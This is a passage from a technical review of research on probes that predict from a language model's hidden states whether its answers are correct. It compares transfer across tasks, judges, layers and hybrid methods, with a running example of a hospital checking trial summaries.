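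Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, so a longer response tends to get a lower value whether or not it is correct. But length can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity, which averages over tokens, was also close to chance (0.03 and 0.01).

The main results come from one random seed. Stacey and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with five seeds, using Llama and three of the datasets. Probes trained on a different task had an average PRR of 0.22, compared with 0.30 for the original seed. When the training data came from the test dataset, the two figures were almost the same (0.58 and 0.59). The loss from a change of task is probably a little larger than the table suggests.

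### Choices that matter only on new data

Several design choices, including the choice of layer, make little difference on familiar data but matter much more when the task changes. Across six models, a middle-layer probe scored 0.59 on familiar data and a last-layer probe scored 0.55. When trained on a different task, the middle-layer probe scored 0.20 and the last-layer probe 0.05. Later layers were clearly better in only one of the six models, Qwen-2.5-3B.

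The main results exaggerate the size of this effect, at least on SciQ. With Llama and the original seed, the middle-layer probe led the last-layer probe by 0.68 after training on a different task. The average lead over five seeds was 0.31.

Averaging over the response also helps most when the task changes. In the wider comparison, averaging beat the last token on all six models after training on a different task (the first section gives the figures for the two main models). It had no advantage on average when the training data came from a mixture of other datasets. Even a random token from the response transferred better to a new task than the last token, with a PRR of 0.20 against 0.09 on the two main models, although it did much worse on data like the training data. One possible reason is that the last token's hidden state depends heavily on how a response ends, and a two-word answer ends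 differently from a summary.

Adding layers to the probe, removing them, or switching to a transformer left the transfer scores about the same or lower. A linear probe trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, scored 0.26 on a new task, about the same as SAPLMA's 0.25. A linear probe fitted by solving the equations exactly scored only 0.05. Both probes have the same form, but the exact solution has more weights than there are training examples and can fit chance patterns in the data. Reducing the hidden states to fewer dimensions before solving raised the score to 0.16.

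More training data helped only slightly. On Llama, quadrupling the number of examples raised SAPLMA's score on a new task from 0.30 to 0.32, while doubling it lowered the score to 0.17, presumably because of noise. Stacey and colleagues also tested a published probe for hallucinated names and other entities, which its developers had trained on 10,000 examples with detailed labels. It scored 0.38 on the short answers and −0.02 on the long ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because the probe was designed to score individual entities rather than whole answers.

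### The choice of judge changes the verdict

The results so far use AlignScore to decide which outputs are correct. In this method, a small language model estimates how well a response agrees with a reference answer. Stacey and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5 as the judge but kept the probes trained on AlignScore. The table gives the results for SAPLMA on Llama.

| Training data | Short answers, AlignScore | Short answers, GPT-5 | Long answers, AlignScore | Long answers, GPT-5 |
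|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test dataset | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The probes still lose accuracy on new data, but much less on short answers. On SciQ, a probe trained only on summaries scored 0.63 with GPT-5 as the judge, close to the 0.69 of a probe trained on SciQ. With AlignScore as the judge, the summary-trained probe scored 0.35 and the SciQ-trained probe scored 0.63.

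These results also leave some doubt about the comparison with sequence probability, because Stacey and colleagues' full comparison of methods uses AlignScore, word overlap and exact match, but not GPT-5's judgements. Sequence probability does well on all three measures, scoring 0.57 to 0.69 on Llama. If it stayed near 0.57 with GPT-5 as the judge, the probe trained on nine other datasets would nearly match it at 0.55, but sequence probability's score might also rise.

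The judge matters even more for long answers. Stacey and colleagues trained probes on GPT-5's judgements and tested them on PubmedQA, again with Llama. With GPT-5 as the judge, the PRR was 0.69 after training on PubmedQA, 0.31 after training on nine other datasets and 0.46 after training on a different task. When AlignScore judged the same answers, the same probes scored −0.08, −0.11 and 0.13, so the two judges must often disagree about which answers are better.

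That can happen on PubmedQA, where the model sometimes explains its answer and sometimes says only "yes" or "no". The bare answers get low AlignScores, even though a judge that checks only the conclusion should accept a bare "yes" when it is correct.

One of the researchers chose the output they preferred in each of 50 pairs from three datasets, then compared the judges' choices with their own. A judge's score is the share of pairs on which it agreed with the researcher minus the share on which it disagreed. AlignScore scored 0.84 on both SciQ and TriviaQA, or about 92% agreement, but only 0.32 on the news summaries in XSum, or about 66% agreement. GPT-5 scored 0.52 on XSum, but with 50 pairs, its lead over AlignScore is well within the margin of error.

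It is therefore too early to conclude that probes for long answers can't transfer. AlignScore doesn't reliably measure the quality of summaries, and a probe can't predict correctness well if the labels don't measure it. The results are more promising when GPT-5 judges the answers, but they are erratic. Among the probes trained on AlignScore, one trained only on summaries of dialogues scored 0.37 on PubmedQA with GPT-5 as the judge, and one trained on three sets of summaries scored 0.06. It isn't obvious why more varied training data would give a much worse result, and each figure comes from a single seed.

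The results on news summaries are probably the most relevant to the hospital. On XSum, a probe trained on nine other datasets scored 0.07 with AlignScore and 0.16 with GPT-5. On CNN/DailyMail, it scored below zero with both. A probe trained on other people's data would probably work poorly on the hospital's own trial summaries.

### Falling back on sequence probability

If a probe is useful only on data similar to its training data, a system can check how similar an output is before relying on the probe. Hybrid Back-Off (HBO), a method from Stacey and colleagues, combines SAPLMA with sequence probability and gives the probe less weight as an output gets further from the training data.

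HBO uses Mahalanobis distance, as one of the detectors for faulty rules of thumb did. It ranks the output's distance among those of the training examples and converts the rank into a number *R* between 0 and 1. The combined score is

$$u = (1-w)\,u_{\text{probe}} + w\,u_{\text{MSP}}, \qquad w = \min(R+0.5,\;1)$$

Here *u*<sub>probe</sub> and *u*<sub>MSP</sub> are the output's ranks, from 0 to 1, when the two methods sort the test outputs by uncertainty. If an output has an *R* of 0.2, it lies closer to the training data than most training examples do, and HBO gives sequence probability a weight of 0.7 and the probe 0.3. If the probe ranks that output at 0.9 and sequence probability at 0.4, the combined score is 0.55. When *R* is 0.5 or higher, the probe gets no weight.

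On short answers, HBO scored 0.66 for Llama and 0.67 for Gemma with training data from the test dataset, better than either of its components. With training data from nine other datasets, it scored 0.61 on both models, slightly better than sequence probability for Llama (0.57) and slightly worse for Gemma (0.64). In the remaining three settings, its scores were identical to those of sequence probability. HBO uses distance from the training data to identify unfamiliar data, and stops using the probe there. This is a sensible use of that distance, which detects errors poorly on its own, but it doesn't make the probe work on distant tasks.

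HBO does worse than the probe alone on long answers, where the sequence probability it falls back on is at chance. Even with training data from the test dataset, HBO scored 0.20 on Llama and 0.03 on Gemma, while the probe scored 0.32 on both. HBO also needs a set of outputs to compute the ranks, so it can't score one response in isolation, though an operator could presumably rank each new response against a store of earlier ones. Stacey and colleagues used SciQ to choose between two versions of the formula, but leaving SciQ out of the results lowers HBO's score on Llama with nine other training datasets only from 0.61 to 0.59.

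### Probes that read only the question

More favourable results come from probes that predict correctness before the model has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the hidden state at the last token of a trivia question and then checked whether the model's answer was right. Their probe is a direction in the space of hidden states, found by subtracting one average from another:

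$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{right}} - \bar{h}_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad s = w \cdot h$$

A new question gets a high score *s* if its hidden state *h* lies far along the direction from questions the model got wrong to those it got right. The tested models came from three families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. About 2,560 training questions were enough to reach the best performance on almost every dataset.

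The direction learned from trivia also predicted success on other question sets about specific fields of knowledge, and did so better than either the model's own stated confidence or predictions based on the question's text. The signal was strongest in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. Some models sometimes answered "I don't know" without being told they could, and their tendency to do so was closely related to the probe's score. This supports the view of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues that the direction represents something like confidence.

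The probe and the methods it was compared with all had trouble with the school maths problems in GSM8K. A trivia question mostly tests whether the model remembers a fact, and the hidden state at the end of the question may already reflect whether it does. A maths problem also depends on calculations the model has yet to perform. That can't be the only reason, though, because probes that Orgad and colleagues trained on maths could predict success fairly well from the end of the question. Some of the signal for maths may already be present there, but in a different direction from the one the probe uses.

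These results are limited as evidence about detecting failures. The comparison did not include sequence probability, which requires an answer, so it doesn't conflict with ProbeDrift's finding that sequence probability is hard to beat. A probe that never reads the answer also couldn't distinguish correct and incorrect summaries of the same trial.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) also read the hidden state at the end of the question, but found that transfer depended on the model. He used three small models and three sets of factual questions: TriviaQA, PopQA and ConfabQA, a new set of 784 questions that includes obscure facts and recent events. For each model, he trained a linear probe on each set and tested it on the other two without any adjustment, which gives six transfers per model. He scored each transfer as the probe's accuracy minus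 that of always guessing the more common outcome.

The probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat guessing by an average of 18.9 percentage points on the set used for training and 15.2 points on the others, keeping about 81% of its margin. It beat guessing in five of the six transfers. The probes for the other two models did worse than guessing on average on sets they were not trained on. One of them, Gemma 2 2B, had the largest margin of the three on the set used for training, so a probe's performance there did not predict how well it would transfer.

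Kazei suggests that the difference comes from how Llama was trained. Meta trained Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and incorrectly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. Model size doesn't seem to be the reason, since a larger Qwen model had nearly the same margin on PopQA as the smaller one. But the models differ in many other ways, and no one has compared versions of the same model with and without this training.

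Refusals may also account for some of the transfer. Kazei's probes put refusals in the same class as wrong answers, and Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions, compared with 1.7% for Qwen3-1.7B. A probe that only predicted refusals could therefore do well on Llama. When Kazei removed the refusals, the Llama probes kept about 83% of their advantage over predictions from the question text, but he tested this on probes trained and tested on the same set of questions, not on the transfers. An operator can notice a refusal without a probe, so some of the 81% may not be useful.

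Kazei's measure may also make the other two models look worse than they are. Suppose 80% of the answers in a new dataset are wrong. Guessing "wrong" every time is 80% accurate. A probe that flags 70% of the wrong answers and passes 70% of the right ones is 70% accurate, ten points worse than guessing, even though it is more likely to flag a wrong answer than a right one. The problem in such a case is the threshold, which an operator could adjust with a few labelled examples. AUROC and PRR depend only on the ranking, so they don't penalise a bad threshold.

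### Probes trained on computer code

Code is a convenient domain for training correctness probes because tests can check whether it works. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of four open models to predict whether a solution would pass its tests. The best AUROC was 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithmic problems. Klassert then tested transfer between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, whose tasks require programming libraries, and between different areas of programming. He concludes that transfer is feasible, but that the performance losses from transfer largely remain for real software projects and depend on the setting. As in ProbeDrift, more complicated probes were not consistently better.

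Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, tried to identify individual wrong lines in model-written code. They collected programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-4o and had stronger models repair the faulty ones with as few changes as possible. They counted a line as wrong if the repair changed it. They trained probes on three benchmarks and tested them on a fourth. The table gives the AUROC for a probe that reads Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hidden states, tested on lines written by the same model.

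| Benchmark left out of training | Probe | Agreement among five new samples | Lowest token probability in the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| MBPP+ | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| RepoCod | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The probe transferred well to the first three benchmarks, which consist of self-contained programming exercises. It was weak on RepoCod, whose tasks come from real projects on GitHub. Gros and Devanbu conclude that a probe for such tasks probably needs some similar training data.

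The probe beat the model's token probabilities on the three sets of exercises, unlike most probes in ProbeDrift. One reason is that the baseline was much weaker here. A low token probability in code may only mean that the model could have chosen another variable name, even if the line is correct. Comparing the code with five new samples worked better than using token probabilities, and it clearly beat the probe on RepoCod. It also beat the probes on all four benchmarks for programs written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's hidden states aren't public, so those probes used the hidden states of a smaller model that was given the code.

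Gros and Devanbu also tested whether a probe trained only on code could detect false statements in ordinary language. They applied it to 1,200 examples from HaluBench, a collection of hallucinated and accurate answers from several fields. It reached an AUROC of 0.72, surprisingly good for such a large change of subject.

The probe's probabilities were too confident, however. Their skill score, which is 0 for always predicting the average error rate and 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.07 after rescaling with labelled examples from HaluBench. The probe could therefore rank answers better than chance, but it gave little information about how likely any one answer was to be wrong.

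This is a single test of one small probe, and Gros and Devanbu did not compare it with a simpler method, such as sequence probability or answer length. Probes that used later layers transferred less well from code to language than those that used the middle layer, which agrees with ProbeDrift.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in what they trained on, what they tested on and how they measured success, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

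| Study | Training data | Test data | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacey and colleagues | Nine other datasets, mostly questions | Short answers | PRR | 0.46 (0.63 on familiar data) |
| Stacey and colleagues | Three sets of summaries | Short answers | PRR | 0.35 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Trivia | Other factual questions | Comparison with stated confidence and question text | Better than both |
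| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Trivia | School maths | Same comparison | All methods struggled |
| Kazei | One set of factual questions | Two other sets | Accuracy above guessing | 15.2 points for Llama, below zero for Gemma and Qwen |
| Gros and Devanbu | Three code benchmarks | Similar exercises | AUROC per line | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| Gros and Devanbu | Three code benchmarks | Real projects | AUROC per line | 0.57 |
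| Gros and Devanbu | Code | Hallucinated answers | AUROC | 0.72 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how much the test data differ from the training data. Probes mostly transfer well from one set of factual questions to another, or from one set of programming exercises to another. They transfer much worse from trivia to maths, from programming exercises to real projects, or from summaries to short answers.

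Whether HUQ-SATMD, one of the hybrids in ProbeDrift, appears to generalise depends on its training data. Trained on nine other datasets, it scored 0.59 on short answers for both Llama and Gemma. Its developers had tested it in a similar setting and reported that it generalised well. Trained only on medical questions, it scored −0.14 on Llama and 0.00 on Gemma.

Stacey and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier papers on probes, 13 of which tested them on unfamiliar data. No two of the 13 used the same combination of datasets. In seven of them, the new method beat every baseline on unfamiliar data, but four of those seven had no baseline based on the model's output probabilities. In ProbeDrift, that baseline was the hardest to beat on short answers.

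The distance between training and test tasks doesn't explain everything, partly because nobody has a good way to measure it in advance. Medical questions seem closer to trivia than news summaries do, yet they were the worst training data for the short-answer tests. The probe trained on medical questions also scored very differently across datasets, with 0.46 on TriviaQA but 0.03 on CoQA. Stacey and colleagues point out that changing the dataset usually changes the subject, answer length and difficulty all at once, so their five settings can't show which matters most.

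The transfer from code to hallucinated answers is the clearest exception, since the two tasks seem the least alike and yet the result is one of the better ones. The detector may be picking up a signal of error that code and ordinary language share, or a feature of HaluBench that happens to resemble a feature of faulty code. Testing on several other datasets, with simple baselines, would help distinguish these explanations.

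### Label-free methods on the same data

Label-free methods avoid a mismatch between training and test tasks because they have no training data. Stacey and colleagues tested nine of them on ProbeDrift's datasets, including sequence probability, perplexity and semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. On short answers, the nine methods' average PRRs ranged from 0.45 to 0.58 for Llama and from 0.48 to 0.64 for Gemma, so all nine beat the SAPLMA probe trained on a different task, at least with AlignScore as the judge. On long answers, all nine scored between −0.10 and 0.10.

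All nine use the model's output, either its token probabilities or a comparison of several answers. Chain-of-Embedding and StALT, which measure the path of the hidden states, were not among them, so it is unknown how they would do under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues' favourable results for Chain-of-Embedding came from other models and mostly from other kinds of task.

The methods in ProbeDrift closest to detection without error-specific probes are SATMD and SATRMD, which measure how far an output's hidden states lie from those of training examples at each layer. They still need correctness labels because they train a probe on these distances. After training on medical questions or on summaries, they scored between −0.15 and 0.21 on Llama's short answers, lower than SAPLMA in every case. SATRMD scored 0.21 to 0.34 on Gemma and beat SAPLMA in two of the three settings, but sequence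 probability scored higher, at 0.64.

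## Is there one signal of error, or a different one for each task?

A probe can fail on a new task because the hidden states there contain no sign of error, or because they contain one that the probe wasn't trained to detect. Better training data might help the hospital if its model's hidden states distinguish right trial summaries from wrong ones, but otherwise no probe will work.

### Three reasons why a probe might not transfer

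A probe trained to detect errors on one task may fail on a new task for any of three reasons. The new task may have no error signal, so the model's internal states are indistinguishable for right and wrong answers. The signal may be present but lie in a direction unrelated to the one the probe learned. Or the two tasks may share a signal that is much weaker than the features specific to each task, so the probe relies mostly on features that don't help with the new task.

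Suppose hidden states consist of only two numbers. Each task has a difference vector, which is the average hidden state for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. This vector can serve as a probe, like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe. The dot product of a probe with a task's difference vector is how much higher the probe scores right answers than wrong ones on that task, on average. The probe does better than chance if the product is positive, no better than chance if it is zero, and worse than chance if it is negative.

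| | Missing signal | Separate directions | Swamped signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference vector, old task | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Difference vector, new task | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, −3) |
| Old probe on the new task | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Probe refitted on the new task | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Probe trained on both tasks, on the new task | 0 | 4.5 | 1 |

Training a probe on several tasks and testing it on a new one is a better way to tell whether each task has its own error direction or the tasks share a signal that other variation obscures. Refitting the probe on the new task fails only if that task has no error signal, so it would work in either case, as would training on the old and new tasks together.

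If tasks share an error signal that is swamped by task-specific parts, averaging their difference vectors tends to cancel those parts and leave the shared one. For example, the average of (1, 3) and (1, −3) is (1, 0), which also works on an unseen task with a difference vector of (1, 2). If each task has a separate direction instead, an unseen task needs its own coordinate. A joint probe of (1.5, 1.5, 0) has a dot product of 0 with an unseen task's vector of (0, 0, 3), so it does no better than guessing on that task.

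### The search for a universal direction

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier test of this kind in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, to find out whether a single flat boundary separates right from wrong answers on every task. A probe they trained only on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, where guessing gives 50%.

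They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which cover three other kinds of task: short factual answers, summaries and sentence completion. Accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for a probe made from the difference between averages. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65%. The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

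These results fit a shared signal obscured by stronger ones better than they fit a separate direction for each task, but the shared signal may not represent truth. The models being probed did not write the answers in these datasets. For many of the text-generation tasks, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to write convincing false answers and took the true ones from the original datasets. A probe could therefore learn some feature of GPT-4-turbo's writing and detect it again on an unseen task. The same 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on examples that included news summaries, could distinguish true from false summaries with 96% to 99% accuracy, which is suspiciously high if it was judging whether the summaries were factually correct.

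### The geometry of right and wrong answers

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the shape of the signal and its transfer in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model the TruthfulQA questions paired with right or wrong answers, and trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state. On held-out questions, AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B.

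A much simpler rule did as well. Cho and colleagues first reduced the hidden states with partial least squares, a method that finds the directions that vary most closely with the labels. Between two and eight directions worked best for each model, and adding more usually hurt. As in CLUE, they then scored a new answer *x* by its distances to the centroids of the correct and incorrect answers:

$$\text{conf}(x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}+e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert}}$$

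Here *μ_c* is the correct centroid and *μ_i* the incorrect one. An answer at distances of 2 and 3 from them scores 0.73. Across nine models, this rule's AUROC was within about 0.02 of a trained linear probe's. Using two or three centroids for each class on Qwen2-7B made the rule perform worse. These results suggest that correct and incorrect answers form two clouds of similar shape in different places, at least on TruthfulQA.

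Most of the methods tested still needed labels. Several label-free features, including the length of the hidden-state vector and how isolated it is from its neighbours, had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62 on three models, where the best supervised methods scored 0.76 to 0.89. One method that uses pairs of opposing answers without knowing which is correct did better, with 0.80 on Qwen2-7B and 0.85 on Mistral-7B, but it was near chance on the smallest GPT-2. The centroid method needed few labels. On that GPT-2 model, it scored 0.69 with 25 labelled answers and 0.76 with 100.

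Cho and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects what a model writes. When they pushed Qwen2-7B's hidden states along it during generation, the error rate was 61% one way and 52% the other. Random directions had no significant effect. The direction therefore has some influence on the answers, though they graded those answers with a simple keyword comparison.

It is less clear how many dimensions the signal occupies. The estimate was five or fewer in a test that swapped parts of the hidden states between right and wrong answers. With one erasure method, removing a single direction reduced detection to chance. With another, AUROC was still 0.72 to 0.75 on three of the larger models after 32 rounds of removal, which is hard to reconcile with the whole signal lying in five dimensions.

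### What joint training restores

A probe trained only on TruthfulQA transferred poorly to SciQ, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and FEVER (claims to verify). For joint training, Cho and colleagues combined TruthfulQA with two of these datasets and tested on the third. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three test datasets for the eight models they tested.

| Model | TruthfulQA itself | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Joint training |
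|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Joint training brought the five instruction-tuned models to between 0.73 and 0.91, but barely helped the GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models are smaller and not instruction-tuned, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning.

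Cho and colleagues attribute the failed transfer to mismatched directions, but in an appendix they describe the signal as shared and obscured by noise. Their results favour the appendix's explanation. If the directions were unrelated, training on two datasets should not help with a third, and removing noise from the TruthfulQA probe should not help with other datasets. But on Qwen2-7B, reducing the hidden states to five directions chosen from TruthfulQA alone raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ and from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA.

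It is unclear how general the shared part is. SciQ and CommonsenseQA are both multiple-choice datasets, so training a probe on one also exposes it to the other's format. For Llama-3.2-3B, the published gains on these two datasets were 24 and 23 percentage points. Its average gain across the three datasets was 15, which implies a change of about −2 on FEVER. The same calculation gives FEVER gains of about 15 points for Qwen2-7B and about 49 for Mistral-7B, although Mistral's transfer scores varied widely between runs.

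TruthfulQA is also an unusual choice for the only training dataset. Its wrong answers are popular misconceptions, which models often label as correct. When asked directly whether an answer was correct, Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.93 to 0.95 on the other three datasets. A probe that learns to reject misconceptions may learn little about ordinary wrong answers. Without results for a probe trained only on SciQ, we can't tell whether joint training works because it combines datasets or because it adds one that resembles the target.

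### Why HaluEval is a poor example of separate directions

The transferred probes did worst on HaluEval, the collection of hallucinated text. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 on it, below chance for all six models with published results, while probes refitted on HaluEval scored 0.98 to 0.99. The directions of the two sets of probes were nearly at right angles, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same line. Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal is present but lies in a different direction.

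But two directions at right angles would normally produce a score near 0.5, and the score here is 0.18. A score well below chance means that right and wrong answers differ along the TruthfulQA direction, but in reverse. This can happen even with a cosine near zero if the hidden states vary so little along that direction that a small reversed difference is enough to separate right answers from wrong ones.

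The refitted probes may also not be detecting hallucination. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 0.98 on HaluEval but only 0.58 on SciQ and 0.55 on CommonsenseQA. It probably doesn't contain enough knowledge to identify nearly every hallucination in one dataset when it scores so poorly on the others. More likely, HaluEval's right and wrong answers differ in some superficial way, such as style or length, that any model represents. A high score after refitting shows that a probe can separate the two groups, but the difference it uses might be unrelated to error.

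### Judging a supplied answer is easier than judging one's own

All of these results come from answers the researchers supplied. Cho and colleagues made one comparison with answers the model chose itself, using multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA so that they could grade the choices exactly. On Qwen2-7B, the centroid method had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own.

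A large drop is to be expected. Suppose a model has learned the answers to 80% of the questions. If a researcher supplies a wrong answer to every question, the model has the information to reject 80% of them. When the model generates its own answers, almost all its mistakes are on the other 20%. The shared signal may therefore mainly indicate that the text conflicts with what the model has learned. Such a signal would help the hospital check summaries written by people, but it would miss many of the model's own mistakes.

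### From city names to sums

Simple statements let researchers change one feature of a task at a time. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on true and false statements about cities and about arithmetic. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and report most of their detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B.

Early truth probes' trouble with negation is a clear example of a swamped signal. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

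Poulis and colleagues traced this to two directions, one that marks truth in both kinds of statement and one that reverses under negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in deeper layers the general one dominated. The directions combine like the vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3), except that the task-specific part shrinks in later layers. Someone who probed only a layer where the reversing direction dominates could therefore wrongly conclude that there is no shared signal.

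The shared signal can also extend across very different subjects. At layer 25, a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of statement about cities. This result would be very unlikely if arithmetic and geography had separate directions. However, the statements are short and clearly true or false.

Transfer was much worse when the model had to count. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on this task scored 0.82, so the model's representations contained relevant information, but a probe trained on an easier version with two cities scored only 0.57.

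The signal itself seemed weaker on longer sums. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Even a probe trained on three operations scored only 0.59 on sums of the same kind when the model was asked whether the sum was correct. The model had to judge an expression such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" without writing any steps, so it may never have worked out the right result. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could solve these problems, and the harder statements were also longer, but a missing signal is a plausible explanation. The hospital could face the same problem if a summary includes a total that its model never calculated.

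Adding an instruction to judge the statement changes the direction too. When the prompt began with "Is the following correct?", the directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the question. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions, so the change probably comes from the request for a judgement rather than its exact wording. These instructions also improved transfer from sums to facts, with an average AUROC of 1.00 after training on one operation and 0.96 after training on two. A model that is about to answer may represent "yes" or "no" in the same way whatever the subject. An operator could use this by adding such a question to the prompt, but would need to refit any probe fitted without it.

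### A signal that transfers in only one direction

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer a question, showed it its own answer, asked whether that answer was correct, and then let it answer again. They used trivia questions from TriviaQA and a reasoning task called MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On MNLI, they analysed only the "neither" cases, where the model often changed its answer.

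Kumaran and colleagues used a probe to predict whether the model would call its own answer correct. The probe read the hidden state at the line break right after the answer, before the request to check it. Its AUROC was 0.986 on TriviaQA and 0.868 on MNLI. The probe trained on MNLI scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, but the one trained on TriviaQA scored only 0.587 on MNLI. They suggest that the MNLI probe captures a general signal, while the TriviaQA probe depends too much on features of its own task.

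To see how this could happen, suppose the difference vector is (1, 0) for MNLI and (1, 3) for TriviaQA, and the hidden states vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. The MNLI probe uses only the first number, which both tasks share, and has an AUROC of 0.92 on both. The TriviaQA probe is almost perfect on TriviaQA, but on MNLI its second number adds only noise, and its AUROC drops to 0.67. A task with a strong signal of its own can therefore be a poor choice for training a general detector, even though the probe does very well on that task.

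This shared signal predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is right. Gemma approved 68% of its wrong trivia answers, so even a probe that perfectly predicted its verdicts would miss those errors. A second type of probe, which predicted whether a revised answer would be correct, did not transfer between tasks. Among wrong answers that the model changed, it scored 0.614 on TriviaQA and 0.862 on MNLI when trained on the same task, but 0.477 and 0.547 when trained on the other. The model may have a fairly general way to express doubt, while its ability to fix a mistake depends on the task.

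### Errors in the computation itself

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which looks for errors in how a model computes a reasoning step rather than in its hidden states alone. CRV replaces part of each layer in Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate that part using a small number of active features that are easier for people to interpret. For each step, CRV builds a graph of how strongly the input tokens and active features influence one another and the output. A classifier made of decision trees then predicts whether the step is wrong from properties of the graph, such as its density and number of active features.

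The table compares the AUROC of CRV with that of other methods on logical expressions, arithmetic and the school maths problems in GSM8K.

| Method | Logic | Arithmetic | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Best of the ten other methods | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Chain-of-Embedding (CoE-C) | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Linear probe on the step's average hidden state | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

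The linear probe did surprisingly poorly, given that the arithmetic probes described earlier were over 90% accurate at the equals sign. Averaging over the whole step may have diluted the signal. Wrong steps were also rare (only 0.2% of the logic steps), which left the probe few errors to learn from.

Zhao and colleagues report that the signatures of error are highly specific to each domain. This is evidence against a single mechanism of failure, and it agrees with the poor transfer of the hallucination neurons between fields. Zhao and colleagues also corrected some faulty reasoning by changing individual features, which suggests that these features help cause errors.

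However, it doesn't rule out a shared signal in the hidden states. Steps in logic problems and word problems probably produce graphs of different sizes whether or not the steps are correct. Decision trees rely on fixed thresholds, such as a certain number of active features, so a threshold learned on one task could fail on another just because the graphs differ in size. Different faults could also produce similar uncertainty in later layers, as noted in the first section. CRV takes too much computing power for routine use, so it is mainly useful to an operator for explaining errors.

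### One shared signal, or several detectors in one?

A jointly trained probe could succeed by finding what the tasks have in common, or by learning a separate cue for each. A linear probe can do the second only to a limited extent. Suppose each of *n* tasks has its own direction at right angles to the others, with equally strong signals and equal variation in every direction. The best single direction for all the tasks then divides the separation on each by √*n*. If a probe trained on one task had an AUROC of 0.92, a joint probe would have 0.84 on each of two tasks, 0.76 on each of four, and 0.59 on each of 41. Real hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, which lets a probe combine more unrelated cues, but still not an unlimited number.

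Liu and colleagues tested probes both with and without training data from the test tasks, which lets us roughly separate the two strategies. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Probe and training data | Short answers | Summaries | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, test tasks left out | 71 | 72 | 66 |
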